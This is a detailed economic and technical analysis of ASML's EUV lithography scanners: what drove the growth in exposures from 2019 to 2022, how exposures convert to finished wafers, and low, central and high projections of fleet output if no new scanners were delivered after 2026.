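
ln(growth in exposures) = ln(growth in scanners) + ln(growth in average rating) + ln(growth in the fraction of rating achieved)

Each growth factor is the later value divided by the earlier one. The hours drop out because every year has practically the same number. Dividing each term on the right by the term on the left gives shares that add to 100%, whatever the order.

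Exposures doubled about 3.1 times between 2019 and 2022. Growth in the number of scanners accounts for almost two of those doublings, the increase in their average rating for 0.3, and the increase in the fraction of that rating achieved for 0.9.

This works only if each scanner's rating is the one it had when ASML delivered it. The rating term then measures only the effect of faster models, and field upgrades count towards the fraction achieved.

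### The result for 2019 to 2022

| | 2019 | 2022 | Growth factor | Logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures | 6 million | 52 million | 8.67 | 2.159 | 100% |
| Average number of scanners | 38.5 | 150.8 | 3.92 | 1.365 | 63% |
| Average rating, wafers per hour | 113 | 136 | 1.21 | 0.190 | 9% |
| Fraction of rating achieved | 16% | 29% | 1.83 | 0.604 | 28% |

The last two rows together make up output per scanner, which grew by a factor of 2.2 and accounts for 37% of the growth.

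The three-year total hides a large change from year to year.

| Year | Growth in scanners | Growth in average rating | Growth in fraction achieved | Shares of growth, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 70% | 6% | 48% | 54%, 6%, 40% |
| 2021 | 58% | 6% | 23% | 64%, 8%, 28% |
| 2022 | 45% | 8% | 1% | 82%, 16%, 2% |

In 2022, nearly all of the 8% rise in output per scanner came from the arrival of the NXE:3600D. The fraction achieved hardly changed. Because ASML rounds its totals, it could have fallen by as much as 4% or risen by as much as 6%, but either would be smaller than the change in 2021.

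The stall is a little surprising, because chipmakers were trying to get more from their machines. ASML said on its January 2022 results call that it had completed an increased number of productivity upgrades in the previous quarter, many of them software, for customers short of capacity. It did not report DUV and EUV upgrades separately, so many of them may have been for DUV machines. Weak demand late in the year could also have hidden an improvement.

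### How far the shares move

The split depends on when a shipped scanner starts to count, on which models ASML delivered, and on the small and heavily rounded exposure count for 2019.

| Assumption | Number of scanners | Faster models | Fraction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as published | 63% | 9% | 28% |
| Scanners start work one quarter after shipment | 67% | 8% | 25% |
| Scanners start work two quarters after shipment | 72% | 7% | 21% |
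| Two quarters in 2019, one quarter in 2022 | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| 5 million exposures in 2019 | 58% | 8% | 34% |
| 7 million exposures in 2019 | 68% | 9% | 22% |
| NXE:3400B rated at 102 wafers per hour, not 112 | 63% | 12% | 25% |
| Slower switch to the NXE:3600D | 63% | 8% | 29% |

In the three rows with a lag, the first column counts scanners at work instead of scanners shipped, so a scanner that finishes its ramp-up adds to the number of scanners. With the published counts, it raises the fraction achieved instead.

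The right lag is hard to determine. Cutress's figure of up to six months dates from 2020. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel also puts on-site assembly of a High-NA EXE:5200B at six months, but that is a bigger machine. ASML's plan for 2022 suggests a shorter lag for Low-NA scanners. The company intended to ship about 55 EUV scanners that year and expected six of them to still be awaiting the customer's formal acceptance at the end of December. If shipments were evenly spaced, six out of 55 a year would mean an average wait of about 40 days. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, also hoped to cut two or three weeks from installation.

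After accepting a scanner, the chipmaker still has to qualify it for its own products before full production. The 40 days also come from a plan, and 2022 was a difficult year for ASML's supply chain. Even so, a lag of one quarter is at least as plausible as two for that year. If the lag did shrink, even less of the growth came from scanners that were already working.

The mix of models matters much less. ASML's *A 20-year dream becomes reality*, its online review of 2019, counts nine NXE:3400Cs among the 26 EUV scanners it shipped that year. AnandTech quoted ASML's chief executive as saying that six of them shipped in the last quarter, so the other three must have shipped earlier. The simple model behind the average ratings includes only eight, all shipped in the last quarter. Correcting this changes the faster-model share by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

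The change to the next model is less well documented. ASML (2021) announced in July 2021 that it had shipped the first NXE:3600D in the second quarter. In October, ASML (2021) told analysts that all the EUV scanners it planned for 2022 would be NXE:3600Ds. The number of NXE:3400Cs among the 25 scanners shipped in the second half of 2021 is unknown. The last row of the table assumes that half were NXE:3400Cs, which barely changes the result.

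Combining assumptions widens the range. With a two-quarter lag and 7 million exposures in 2019, the number of scanners accounts for 77% of the growth and the fraction achieved for 15%. If a dozen older scanners were still in use, the number of scanners would account for 54%, or 50% if 2019 also had only 5 million exposures. The number of scanners therefore accounts for roughly half to three-quarters of the growth, and faster models for about a tenth.

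### The same method applied to TSMC

TSMC's figures for 2019 to 2023 give a similar split, although they don't quite agree with each other.

| Figures used | Number of scanners | Output per scanner |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC: 10 times the scanners, 30 times the wafers | 68% | 32% |
| TSMC: 10 times the scanners, 2 times the wafers per day | 77% | 23% |
| TSMC: 7 times the average number of scanners, 2 times the wafers per day | 74% | 26% |
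| World, 2019 to 2022, counts as published | 63% | 37% |
| World, 2019 to 2022, two-quarter lag | 72% | 28% |

The versions that use the doubling, the more reliable figure, come close to the worldwide split calculated with a two-quarter lag. That would make sense if TSMC measured wafers per day only on scanners already in production, because its doubling would then also exclude ramp-up.

TSMC has not disclosed which models it owns, so splitting the doubling further requires an assumption. If TSMC had the same mix of models as the world as a whole, its scanners' average rating rose by about 26% between 2019 and 2023, which is a third of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. The remaining two-thirds, a 59% rise, would have come from dose, photoresist, pellicles, maintenance and everything else. Shilov wrote that TSMC had apparently achieved its productivity gains with innovations developed in-house.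 That probably gives TSMC too much credit, because some of the improvement came from ASML supplying better scanners.

### Embodied and disembodied technical change

Economists make a similar distinction when they study why factories produce more over time. They call technical change embodied if it reaches production only through new equipment, and disembodied if it also raises the output of equipment already in place.

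A 1957 paper by the economist Robert Solow, which helped create the standard way of accounting for growth, treated old and new machines as if they benefited equally from progress. He soon came to think that this understated the role of investment, and wrote a second paper in which all new technology had to arrive in new equipment. Solow (2001), in *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"*, gave the example that better jet engines did nothing for productivity until airlines bought jets. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, quote his complaint in the second paper that the older approach made all progress look like "time-and-motion study", which reorganises work without changing the machines.

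The NXE:3800E's faster wafer stages are embodied change, since a chipmaker gets them by buying the scanner. A lower dose or a better schedule is disembodied change, and field upgrades fall in between. Solow pointed out that embodiment can matter very little when a new technology is cheap to retrofit to old equipment. Some EUV technology reaches old machines this way. For example, the larger upgrade package for the NXE:3400C brings it up to the rating of a new NXE:3600D.

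Output per installed EUV scanner rose by 30% a year from 2019 to 2022, but part of that growth came from deliveries of faster models. Without their effect, the rise was 22% a year. This difference matters when projecting past growth forward.

Solow also explained why embodied progress can be hard to see in data. It affects output through the average age of the equipment, and as long as that age stays about the same, an economy with embodied progress looks like one without it. The EUV fleet has always been young. If ASML spread its deliveries evenly over each year, the average scanner was roughly one year old at the end of 2019 and two at the end of 2022. If deliveries stopped, the average age would rise by one year every year. The average delivered rating would stop rising once the last new machines had been in the count for a full year.

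### The low starting point in 2019

Even 22% a year is a poor guide to how fast output per installed scanner can keep growing, because 2019 is a low baseline. Samsung was already making chips with EUV that year, but TSMC began volume production with it only in the second quarter, and Intel was not yet using it in production.

The machines could expose many more wafers than they did. The average scanner exposed 427 a day, while ASML's review of the year reports that an NXE:3400C had demonstrated over 2,000 a day under a memory-chip customer's conditions.

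Part of the later gain was therefore a one-time catch-up. If scanners take two quarters after shipment to be ready for work, the share of shipped scanners that were ready rose from 70% to 84% between 2019 and 2022. That increase accounts for about 8 of the 37 percentage points attributed to output per scanner. Faster models account for about 7 more. Less downtime accounts for about another 8 if average availability rose from 75% to 90%, but only about 3 if it started at 85%.

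That leaves roughly 13 to 18 points for upgrades, lower doses and less idle time. Upgrades could account for at most 5 of those points, even if every NXE:3400B and NXE:3400C had received the largest package listed for it. Most of the rest must have come from chipmakers running their scanners more of the time or at lower doses.

Greenwood and Jovanovic describe a similar pattern for new technology in general, in which productivity is low while people learn to use the equipment and then climbs steeply. They use this learning curve to help explain why measured US productivity growth slowed after 1973, just as information technology was spreading. If EUV followed the same pattern, much of the early improvement would have been disembodied but still temporary, because a chipmaker learns the basics of running a new kind of machine only once.

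Moving the starting year shows how much the low base matters:

| Period | Number of scanners | Faster models | Fraction achieved | Yearly growth in fraction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | 63% | 9% | 28% | 22% |
| 2020 to 2022 | 71% | 11% | 18% | 11% |
| 2021 to 2022 | 82% | 16% | 2% | 1% |

A two-quarter lag lowers the yearly figure for 2019 to 2022 from 22% to 16%, but the slowdown remains. With that lag, the fraction achieved by working scanners rises by 38% in 2020 and 17% in 2021, then falls by 2% in 2022. If the lag lengthened to three quarters in 2022, the fraction would instead have risen by about 10% that year.

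### From 2022 to 2026

Without a newer count of exposures, the same calculation can give only a range for later years. Its most certain input is the number of scanners. ASML's *Presentation Investor Relations Q4 FY 2024* (2025) lists 53 EUV scanners sold in 2023, some of which had shipped in 2022. If six had shipped early, as ASML had planned, and no similar backlog built up at the end of 2023, ASML shipped about 47 in 2023, close to the 45 assumed for the average ratings.

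The table below uses the low and high cases for 2025 and adds a middle case in which scanners achieve 29% of their rating, as in 2022.

| 2022 to 2025 | Low case | Same use as in 2022 | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposures per scanner in 2025 | 345,000 | 387,000 | 500,000 |
| Fraction of rating achieved in 2025 | 26% | 29% | 37% |
| Share from number of scanners | 100% | 85% | 65% |
| Share from faster models | 19% | 15% | 11% |
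| Share from fraction achieved | −19% | 0% | 24% |

The low case has a negative share because output per scanner stays flat in that case even though the average rating rose by 12%, which would mean the scanners achieved a smaller fraction of their rating. That is hard to reconcile with the field upgrades and heavier use that ASML reported for 2025. The number of scanners probably contributed 65% to 85% of the growth, the range between the middle and high cases. Extending the period to 2026 gives almost the same range, 63% to 82%.

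By contrast, the capacity that ASML delivers each year has grown since 2021 mainly because new scanners are faster. In October 2021, the company expected to more than double its yearly output of EUV scanners by 2025 and to more than triple the wafer capacity they provided, which implied scanners about 1.5 times as fast. The average rated speed of a newly delivered Low-NA scanner rose by nearly that much, from between 142 and 150 wafers per hour in 2021 to about 214 in 2025. But yearly output did not double, since ASML shipped 42 scanners in 2021 and sold 44 Low-NA machines in 2025.

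Faster scanners therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of the growth in capacity added per year between 2021 and 2025, while most of the growth in total exposures came from having more scanners. Both are true because deliveries held steady at 40-odd a year, so the fleet kept growing.

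## From exposures to finished wafers

Exposures rose almost ninefold between 2019 and 2022, but finished wafers rose much less, perhaps two- to sixfold, because newer processes use EUV for more layers of each chip.

### EUV layers by process

*ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reports that TSMC's first EUV process, N7+, has up to four EUV layers and its 5-nanometre process, N5, has up to 14. It also quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, as saying that N5 has over 10 layers and N3, the 3-nanometre process, has over 20.

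Analysts have given more exact numbers for N3. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*, reported up to 25 EUV layers for N3 and up to 19 for N3E, a simpler and cheaper version. He attributed both numbers to the investment bank China Renaissance and the research firm SemiAnalysis. For N2, the 2-nanometre process, the newsletter siliconmatter (2024), in *ASML debunks peak litho narrative*, expected 20 or more layers.

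DRAM, the main working memory in computers, needs far fewer EUV layers. Its makers call recent generations 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. Samsung started with one EUV layer at 1z, according to SemiWiki, and later announced five for its 14-nanometre DRAM, according to van Gerven. SK hynix went from one layer at 1a to four at 1b and planned at least five at 1c, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix ramps 1c DRAM to 6 EUV layers*, which drew on a Korean press report.

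The companies' EUV layer counts differ most at 1c. TrendForce cited a Korean report of up to seven layers at Samsung, but Lee (2025) reported that Samsung had decided to use 30% fewer EUV layers than it had planned two or three years earlier. Lee (2025) also reported that Micron used EUV for only one layer of its equivalent process, 1γ.

| Process | EUV layers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N7+ | up to 4 | Trade press, drawing on TSMC and ASML |
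| TSMC N5 | over 10 | ASML's chief executive |
| TSMC N5 | up to 14 | Trade press, drawing on TSMC and ASML |
| TSMC N3 | over 20 | ASML's chief executive |
| TSMC N3 | up to 25 | Analysts' estimate |
| TSMC N3E | up to 19 | Analysts' estimate |
| TSMC N2 | 20 or more | Analyst's estimate |
| Samsung 14-nanometre DRAM | 5 | Samsung |
| Samsung 1c DRAM | up to 7 | Korean press |
| SK hynix 1a, 1b and 1c DRAM | 1, 4, and 5 or more | Korean press |
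| Micron 1γ DRAM | 1 | Korean press |

### Layers that need two exposures

When a pattern is too fine for a single Low-NA exposure, the chipmaker splits it between two masks, and exposes and etches the wafer once with each. SemiAnalysis points out that this doubles the lithography cost of the layer and adds work for many other machines.

Shilov reported that N3 needs double patterning on some EUV layers and that N3E needs it on none. Byrne, in *N3E Will Be TSMC's Main 3nm Node*, wrote only that N3E has fewer double-patterned layers. It is unclear whether the estimate of 25 for N3 counts a double-patterned layer once or twice. If it counts each one once, and five layers need two exposures, each wafer goes through a scanner 30 times.

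A simpler process can therefore raise the output of finished wafers without any change to the scanners. Cutting the number of exposures per wafer from 25 to 19 yields 32% more wafers for the same total number of exposures. New equipment could also reduce the exposures needed. Applied Materials, another maker of chip equipment, claims that its Sculpta machine can match the result of double patterning with one exposure.

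ASML publishes averages in exposures instead of layers, which avoids the problem of double patterning. *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending* (Harchandani, 2024) put the 2025 average at 19 to 21 exposures per wafer for advanced logic chips, such as processors, and five for DRAM.

### Converting the 2022 exposures

The running totals from Maas and colleagues give 52 million exposures in 2022. That is enough for 3.7 million finished wafers at 14 exposures per wafer, roughly the number for N5, or 2.6 million at 20 per wafer. Monthly output would therefore be about 220,000 to 310,000 wafers.

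*Assessing EUV Wafer Output* (Chen, 2023) estimated world output at about 250,000 EUV wafers a month, which falls within that range. The estimate was based on a report that TSMC made up to 150,000 a month and assumed that TSMC accounted for 60% of the total.

Chen nevertheless arrived at an average of 57 exposures per production wafer, far more than any process in the table needs. He seems to have divided a quarter's exposures by a month's wafers. His figures give about 14 million exposures for the fourth quarter of 2022 (904 a day per scanner, on an average of 172 scanners, for 90 days), or about 4.7 million a month. Dividing that by his monthly output of 250,000 wafers gives about 19 exposures per wafer.

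Even 19 exposures per wafer is probably too high for production alone, because some exposures go to test wafers and process development. If production wafers averaged 15 exposures, the number of EUV layers Chen assumed, they would account for 80% of all exposures. Excluding the other 20% lowers the 2022 estimate to between 2.1 and 3.0 million finished wafers.

Memory and older logic processes push the estimate the other way, because they need few exposures per wafer. ASML's *Form 6-K* (2022) put DRAM demand at 1.4 million wafers a month in 2020. If a tenth of that volume used EUV in 2022, with three exposures per wafer, 5 million exposures would have produced 1.7 million memory wafers that year. The remaining 47 million exposures would have produced 3.4 million logic wafers at 14 exposures each, for an overall average of about 10 exposures per wafer.

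TSMC's 6-nanometre process, N6, lowers the average further because it uses no more than five EUV layers, according to siliconmatter. Chen's world total may also be too low. The 60% share used to calculate it matches TSMC's stated share of EUV exposures in 2020, but TSMC's share of finished wafers would be smaller if its rivals' wafers needed fewer exposures each. If TSMC made 40% of finished EUV wafers, the world total would be 375,000 a month.

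### How exposures can double while wafers barely rise

A hypothetical scanner makes 200,000 exposures a year, all for a process that needs 10 EUV exposures per wafer. Some years later it makes 400,000 a year, but three-quarters of them are for a newer process that needs 20 per wafer.

| | First year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures for the older process | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Exposures for the newer process | 0 | 300,000 |
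| Total exposures | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Finished wafers, older process | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Finished wafers, newer process | 0 | 15,000 |
| Total finished wafers | 20,000 | 25,000 |

Exposures double, but finished wafers rise by only 25%. If the chipmaker moved all its production to the newer process, finished wafers would not rise.

According to AnandTech's *ASML to Ship 30 EUV Scanners in 2019* (2019), ASML's planning rule was that a factory needs one scanner per EUV layer for every 45,000 or so wafers it starts each month, which is about 1,500 exposures per scanner per day. At that rate, one scanner supports about 11,250 N7+ wafers, 3,200 N5 wafers or 1,800 N3 wafers a month.

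### Finished wafers per scanner, 2019 to 2022

Exposures per scanner grew by a factor of 2.2, from 156,000 to 345,000. If the average wafer needed four exposures in 2019, as N7+ wafers did, then finished wafers per scanner rose only if the average in 2022 was below about nine exposures per wafer.

The table compares three averages for 2022. In the middle column, every exposure counts as production. The last column is based on the assumption that half of the 2019 exposures and a fifth of the 2022 exposures went to tests and development.

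| Exposures per wafer in 2022 | All exposures for production | With test and development wafers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39,000 to 34,500, down 12% | 19,500 to 27,600, up 42% |
| 14 | 39,000 to 24,600, down 37% | 19,500 to 19,700, up 1% |
| 20 | 39,000 to 17,300, down 56% | 19,500 to 13,800, down 29% |

The last column is probably closer to the truth because TSMC did so much development work in 2019, but the figure of one half and the average of four are both guesses. If the average in 2019 was five, the upper end of siliconmatter's estimate for N7+, every result for 2022 would be a quarter higher relative to 2019. The best case would then be a rise of 77%, well short of the 121% rise in exposures.

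For the logic processes alone, an average of 14 or more exposures per wafer is a better estimate. At that average, finished wafers per scanner stayed flat or fell, unless development used even more of the 2019 exposures.

Wafer counts are also an imperfect measure of chip output, because newer processes fit more transistors on each wafer. TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC* gives N5 up to 1.8 times the transistor density of N7, the 7-nanometre process that preceded N7+. But N5 needs 3.5 times as many EUV exposures as N7+, so transistors per exposure fell by about half.

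The next step, from N5 to N3E, was more favorable. By Shilov's figures, N3E packs logic transistors 1.6 times as densely as N5 and needs about 1.36 times as many exposures, which gives up to 18% more logic transistors per exposure. Whole chips gain less because their built-in memory cells are the same size in both processes.

### The part used for memory chips

TSMC, which makes logic chips, had about 60% of the world's Low-NA scanners at the end of 2025, so memory makers could have had only part of the other 40%. TrendForce (2025) cited a Korean report that SK hynix had around 20 scanners, some of them for research. That was about 7% of the installed base. Intel had more scanners than SK hynix at the end of 2024, so the share used for memory was probably no more than a third, even if Samsung used all its scanners for DRAM. Samsung also makes logic chips, so the share was more likely 10%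 to 25%.

ASML's demand figures would give memory a higher share of exposures, 38%. Harchandani put 2025 demand at 0.7 million wafers a month for logic at 7 nanometres and below, and 1.7 million for DRAM. At 20 exposures per logic wafer and five per DRAM wafer, that is 168 million exposures a year for logic and 102 million for DRAM.

But those add up to 270 million exposures, nearly twice the high estimate of 150 million for 2025, so the averages can't apply to every wafer. Many wafers in both groups still need no EUV, including those made on the original N7 and on older DRAM processes. If a smaller fraction of DRAM wafers than logic wafers used EUV, memory's true share would be below 38%.

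In a podcast interview, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that the chips for one gigawatt of AI data centres take 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers, and that these wafers need about 2 million EUV exposures in total. The 3-nanometre wafers account for 1.1 million exposures, at 20 per wafer. If the 5-nanometre wafers need 14 each, about 0.8 million exposures, or 41% of the total, are left for DRAM.

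Patel assumed that a scanner exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. It would then make about 590,000 exposures a year, slightly above the high case for 2026. That is enough for about 30,000 3-nanometre wafers or nearly 120,000 DRAM wafers.

Memory's share is probably growing. On its July 2026 call (transcribed by StatementDog), ASML said it expected its system sales to memory makers to rise by over 75% that year, compared with over 25% for advanced logic. Those figures include DUV machines, but ASML said that the newest DRAM generations use more EUV layers. A shift towards memory would mean more finished wafers per scanner, since a DRAM wafer needs about a quarter as many exposures as an advanced logic wafer.

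In *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, Chen (2026) took a large SK hynix order as evidence that scanners are slow in practice. He estimated the order at about 40 machines and assumed that 20 of them would support 100,000 new DRAM wafers a month with five EUV layers each. That comes to only 833 exposures per scanner per day. Under ASML's 2019 rule, the same output would require about 11 scanners instead of 20. But the order is weak evidence that scanners are slow, because SK hynix may have bought some of the 20 for research or for later processes with more EUV layers.

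### Exposures that EUV replaces

Chipmakers add EUV layers partly because one EUV exposure can replace several DUV exposures. Cutress put the ratio at three or four to one. Estimates from siliconmatter are a little lower, with N5's 14 or 15 EUV layers replacing 30 to 40 DUV exposures, or two to three each.

Replacing several DUV exposures with one EUV exposure saves time on the DUV machines and on the equipment that etches and cleans the wafer between exposures. It doesn't change the number of exposures per EUV scanner, because the scanner makes one exposure whether that replaces one DUV exposure or four.

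Replacing DUV exposures with EUV can raise the number of EUV exposures without producing more wafers. When a customer moves from N7, which uses no EUV, to N6, up to five EUV exposures replace 10 to 12 DUV exposures on each wafer. A factory that switched 10,000 wafers a month would perform as many as 50,000 more EUV exposures a month and still produce 10,000 wafers.

### Exposures per wafer by 2030

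Harchandani expected the average advanced logic wafer to need 25 to 30 exposures by 2030, and the average DRAM wafer seven to ten. These totals count each High-NA exposure as two Low-NA exposures, a conversion Dassen (2024) also specified in *Business model and capital allocation strategy*. Since four to six of the logic exposures would be High-NA, a logic wafer would go through a scanner about 21 to 24 times. A chipmaker with only Low-NA scanners would need the full 25 to 30 passes.

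An increase from 20 exposures per wafer in 2025 to 27.5 in 2030, the midpoints for those years, would require 38% more exposures for the same number of wafers. A factory with a fixed set of Low-NA scanners would then need to raise output per scanner by 6.6% a year to keep its production of finished wafers level. It could avoid the extra exposures by staying with an older process, but each wafer would then hold fewer transistors.

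## How fast output could grow with no new scanners

If ASML delivered its last Low-NA scanner at the end of 2026, total exposures would probably rise by about a quarter in 2027 and be about 40% above their 2026 level by 2031. After that they would hardly grow. More than half of the rise would come from scanners delivered shortly before deliveries stopped, and the rest from upgrades and better use. These figures are an original calculation, not a forecast by ASML or a chipmaker. The range for growth by 2031 is 3% to 88%.

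### The model

The calculation multiplies five factors:

exposures relative to 2026 = ramp-up × upgrades × running time × dose × share of scanners not retired

The number of scanners is fixed, apart from retirements. Upgrades raise their average rating, while running time and dose affect how much of that rating they achieve. Under the earlier delivery assumptions, customers will have 377 Low-NA scanners at the end of 2026.

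| Model | Scanners | Wafers per hour at delivery | Combined wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 45 | 112 | 5,000 |
| NXE:3400C | 57 | 135 | 7,700 |
| NXE:3600D | 171 | 160 | 27,400 |
| NXE:3800E | 104 | 195 to 230 | 23,200 |
| All | 377 | 168 on average | 63,300 |

The model assumes that scanner deliveries stop worldwide on 31 December 2026, that ASML spread its 2025 and 2026 deliveries evenly over each year, and that a new scanner achieves the same fraction of its rating as an old one once it is working. It also assumes that chipmakers always have enough orders to keep their scanners busy. A recession could cut exposures by more than any of the gains below would add.

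Upgrades, running time and dose each have a ceiling, and in the model each moves 30% of the remaining way to its ceiling every year. About half the possible gain therefore comes in the first two years, and about half of the rest in the next two. The 30% rate comes from fitting the same kind of curve to data from 2019 to 2021.

High-NA scanners are left out because they make so few exposures. Ten were running in July 2026, and if each reached 1,500 exposures a day, together they would make about 5.5 million a year. That is 4% of the Low-NA fleet's output in 2026, which was roughly 143 million exposures, assuming the fleet achieved the same fraction of its rating as in 2022.

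### Ramp-up of the last deliveries

Even if every scanner started work on the day it shipped, the fleet's rated capacity would be 13% higher in 2027 than in 2026, because scanners delivered during 2026 would work for all of 2027.

Setup time makes the boost larger, because fewer of the new scanners contribute in 2026. If scanners start production one quarter after shipment, rated capacity at work rises by 19% in 2027 and another 1% in 2028, or 20% in total. If they start two quarters after shipment, it rises by 24% and then 3%, or 27% in total. After 2028, this source adds no further growth because the last scanners are already in full production.

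ASML's sales in 2026 were higher in the second half of the year. If two-thirds of the year's scanners shipped after June, the total boost with a one-quarter lag would be 22% instead of 20%.

### Field upgrades

The known upgrades would raise the combined rating of these 377 scanners by 12% if every machine went from its original rating to the best one shown for its model. The best ratings are 137 wafers per hour for the NXE:3400B, 160 for the NXE:3400C, 185 for the NXE:3600D and 230 for the NXE:3800E. More than half of the gain would come from the NXE:3600D, whose best rating is based on a 2022 test at ASML's factory.

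Some of the 12% is already in use. ASML finished most of the upgrades to the first NXE:3800Es in 2025, and customers bought many more upgrades in 2026. But ASML is still developing new ones. In the third-quarter results interview transcribed in *ASML Holding NV* (2026), finance chief Roger Dassen said the company was doing so "very aggressively" because upgrades quickly give customers extra capacity in their existing factories.

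The low path allows 5% for upgrades, which would be right if customers had already installed more than half of the known upgrades and ASML offered nothing better. The central path allows the full 12%, assuming the new upgrades planned for 2027 and 2028 make up for those already installed.

The high path adds an upgrade that would bring the NXE:3800E to 260 wafers per hour, the rating of the coming NXE:3800F. This upgrade raises the fleet's total gain to 17%, but it is unclear whether ASML will sell it. On the July 2026 call transcribed by StatementDog, an analyst described the two models' base systems as very similar and asked how customers chose between upgrading an E and buying an F. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet replied that customers wanted both, but he didn't say that an upgraded E would match an F.

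If deliveries of new scanners stopped, the development of upgrades could speed up or slow down. Upgrades would be all ASML could sell to customers who wanted more EUV capacity, and its engineers would have more time to work on old machines. But ASML would also lose much of the income that pays for its research. New machines of all kinds brought in €6.6 billion of its €9.3 billion in sales in the second quarter of 2026 (ASML, 2026).

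### Whether the 1,000-watt source could fit delivered scanners

The largest possible upgrade is a much stronger light source. Michael Purvis, ASML's lead source technologist, told Reuters that the company has sustained 1,000 watts, up from 600, under the operating requirements that customers' machines have to meet. The demonstration used a pre-series system, according to heise online. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026), which relays the Reuters interviews, cites another ASML executive's estimate of about 330 wafers per hour by 2030. Two months later, ASML (2026) gave the date as 2031.

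ASML didn't say in these announcements whether the source would fit scanners already in customers' factories, but it has probably raised source power at customers' sites before. A field upgrade took the first NXE:3800Es from 195 to 220 wafers per hour, which matches the increase the throughput formula gives for going from 400 to 500 watts.

Doubling the power is harder, because the rest of the scanner has to withstand the extra light. More light heats the mirrors, which distorts the pattern. Maas and colleagues list adjustable optics that counteract mirror heating among the NXE:3800E's new features, which suggests that heating would be a bigger problem on older models. In their pellicle roadmap, higher power also requires new membrane materials.

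With a 1,000-watt source but unchanged mechanics, the formula gives at most 295 wafers per hour for the NXE:3800E and 243 for the NXE:3600D, so a new source alone would not bring either scanner to 330.

Only the high path includes the new source, and it assumes that ASML fits it to NXE:3800Es from 2031. That adds only 5% to the fleet's combined rating, because these machines are 104 of the 377 scanners and would already be running at 260 wafers per hour. Fitting the source to every NXE:3600D would add another 13%, more than all the known upgrades together.

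Longer-term growth depends even more on new mechanics. According to *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026), throughput should eventually reach 400 to 500 wafers per hour, and source power will not limit it. At 500 wafers per hour, a scanner has 7.2 seconds per wafer, less than the NXE:3800E now needs just for movement and exchange. A scanner that fast would need different stages, so most of this progress would probably reach chipmakers only through new scanners.

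### Running time

In 2026, the average scanner probably achieved between 24% and 40% of its rating. A scanner that is available 90% of the time and never waits for a wafer could achieve 70% at a dose of 45 mJ/cm², or 58% at 60 mJ/cm². Chipmakers are unlikely to close most of this gap.

Chipmakers already have a strong reason to keep their scanners running. ASML said in April 2026 that its memory customers had sold all they could make that year, and Fouquet said in October that customers expected their own supply to fall short of demand until at least 2028. Any hours that scanners once stood idle for lack of orders have gone back into production. If many scanners still stand idle during the shortage, the cause must be something other than demand, such as too few coating machines, a poor flow of wafers or a scanner reserved for research.

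Problems of that kind take longer to fix. Adding coating machines, for example, takes floor space, which chipmakers were short of in 2026. But if scanner deliveries stopped, chipmakers would have more reason to move research machines into production, or to build coating capacity around the scanners they had.

The low path therefore includes no gain in running time, the central path a 10% gain, and the high path a 25% gain. A 25% gain would be plausible if the companies that trailed TSMC in 2021 still trail it somewhat, because matching TSMC that year would have raised the world's average output per scanner by 30%. But it is realistic only if scanners achieved about 30% of their rating in 2026. If they were already at 40%, the same gain would take them to 50%, well above the 41% that Patel assumed when he estimated how many scanners AI data centres need.

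### Dose

According to the formula, output per scanner would rise by about 7% if chipmakers cut the dose from 45 to 40 mJ/cm², and fall by about 6% if they raised it to 50. The results are nearly the same for the NXE:3600D and the NXE:3800E.

Smaller features tend to raise the dose, but chipmakers with a fixed set of scanners would have a strong incentive to keep it low. In the central path, the dose stays the same, and the other two paths use the 6% loss and the 7% gain.

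### Retirements

Maas and colleagues count scanners shipped, not scanners in use, so their slides don't show how quickly scanners are retired. ASML shipped the first NXE:3400Bs in 2017, and they would be 19 years old in 2036. If no new scanners were available, owners could not replace these machines, so they would probably keep them running for as long as ASML could supply parts.

The low path removes 1.5% of the fleet's capacity each year. By 2036, that is equivalent to losing every NXE:3400B and half of the NXE:3400Cs. The central path removes 0.5% a year, and the high path removes none.

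### Low, central and high paths

| Eventual effect on exposures | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp-up | +13% | +20% | +27% |
| Field upgrades | +5% | +12% | +17% |
| 1,000-watt source, from 2031 | 0 | 0 | +5% |
| Running time | 0 | +10% | +25% |
| Dose | −6% | 0 | +7% |
| Retirements, each year | −1.5% | −0.5% | 0 |

Each path has two versions. ASML keeps servicing scanners in both, but sells upgrades only in the first. Without upgrades, the second and third rows of the table drop out and the rest stay the same.

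| Total growth in exposures since 2026 | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, with upgrades | 11% | 7% | 3% | −4% |
| Central, with upgrades | 26% | 36% | 39% | 40% |
| High, with upgrades | 42% | 72% | 88% | 106% |
| Low, service only | 9% | 4% | −1% | −9% |
| Central, service only | 22% | 26% | 27% | 25% |
| High, service only | 36% | 55% | 63% | 69% |

In the central path with upgrades, the average over ten years is 3.4% a year. This average hides how uneven the growth is.

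| Growth per year | 2027 | 2028–2029 | 2030–2031 | 2032–2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, with upgrades | 11% | −1.7% | −1.6% | −1.5% |
| Central, with upgrades | 26% | 3.6% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| High, with upgrades | 42% | 9.8% | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Low, service only | 9% | −2.6% | −2.0% | −1.7% |
| Central, service only | 22% | 1.6% | 0.3% | −0.2% |
| High, service only | 36% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 0.8% |

For example, the central figure for 2029 is 1.36, the product of 1.20 for ramp-up, 1.079 for upgrades, 1.066 for running time and 0.985 for retirements. The upgrade factor is 1.079 because upgrades have delivered about 66% of their eventual 12% gain by then.

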